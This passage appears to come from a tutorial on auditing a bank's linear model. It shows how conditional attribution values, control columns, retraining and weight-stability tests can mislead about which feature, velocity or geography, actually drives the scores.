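| Bank's report | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.34 | |
| Perturbation, average as replacement | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Marginal values | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Conditional values | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.34 | |
| Conditional values with control column | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Weight × spread left given the others | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0 |

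The auditor first runs the perturbation test, in which geography ranks last, with at most a tenth of velocity's effect. Shuffling velocity produces outputs with a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for real customers, so there is no sign of extreme extrapolation. The bank's figures match the conditional values, not the marginal ones, so geography's rank comes from its correlation with the two drivers.

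The auditor then builds a control column with the same formula as geography but new random noise. Under conditional values, the control scores 0.23, the same as geography and velocity to two decimal places. Geography's score is therefore no higher than the score of a column that is not an input to the model.

Grouping correlated features doesn't help here. Geography has a correlation of 0.7 with each driver, so a threshold of 0.5 puts all three features into one group, and that group receives all the attribution.

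The last row of the table gives the right order but makes every feature look weak, because any two features nearly determine the third. If the bank retrained the model without velocity, the average squared error would rise by only 0.012, or 2.4% of the output's variance. An auditor who ran only this test might conclude that the strongest driver hardly matters.

For the stability test, suppose the bank refits the model by ordinary regression on a new sample of 1,000 customers each time, and the outcome contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because the model is linear, the auditor can compare the fitted weights directly:

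| Pair | Average gap | Standard deviation | Single models that reverse the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Velocity and device age | 0.20 | 0.04 | Almost none |
| Velocity and geography | 0.50 | 0.38 | 9% |
| Device age and geography | 0.30 | 0.38 | 22% |

The gap between velocity and device age is the smallest but the most stable, because the two features are independent. More than a fifth of single models reverse the order of device age and geography, yet 25 models would give an expected Z of 3.9, well above the 1.96 threshold. Averaging five models would reduce the rate of reversals to about 4%.

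The auditor has to be careful with cases where velocity and geography disagree, because other features may differ too. Among customers whose velocity is one standard deviation above average and whose geography score is one below, the average output is 0.32 below the overall average. Their device age, typically 2.3 standard deviations below average, lowers the output and makes it look as if the model follows geography. If the auditor constructs the same combination with an average device age, the output is 0.50 above average, so the model follows velocity.

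That constructed customer is far outside the data, which is harmless for a weighted sum but might not be for a random forest. A more cautious version of the test varies each feature only within two of its remaining standard deviations. Varying velocity this way moves the output by 0.44, and varying geography moves it by 0.03.

Finally, the auditor swaps the weights of velocity and geography and repeats the bank's calculation. Marginal values rank geography first only after the swap. Conditional values rank it first both times, and in the new model they are 0.42 for geography, 0.40 for device age and 0.20 for velocity. The bank's method would rank geography first whether its weight was 0.05 or 0.55. The auditor can ask the bank to correct its records to list velocity as the main driver of the original model's scores.
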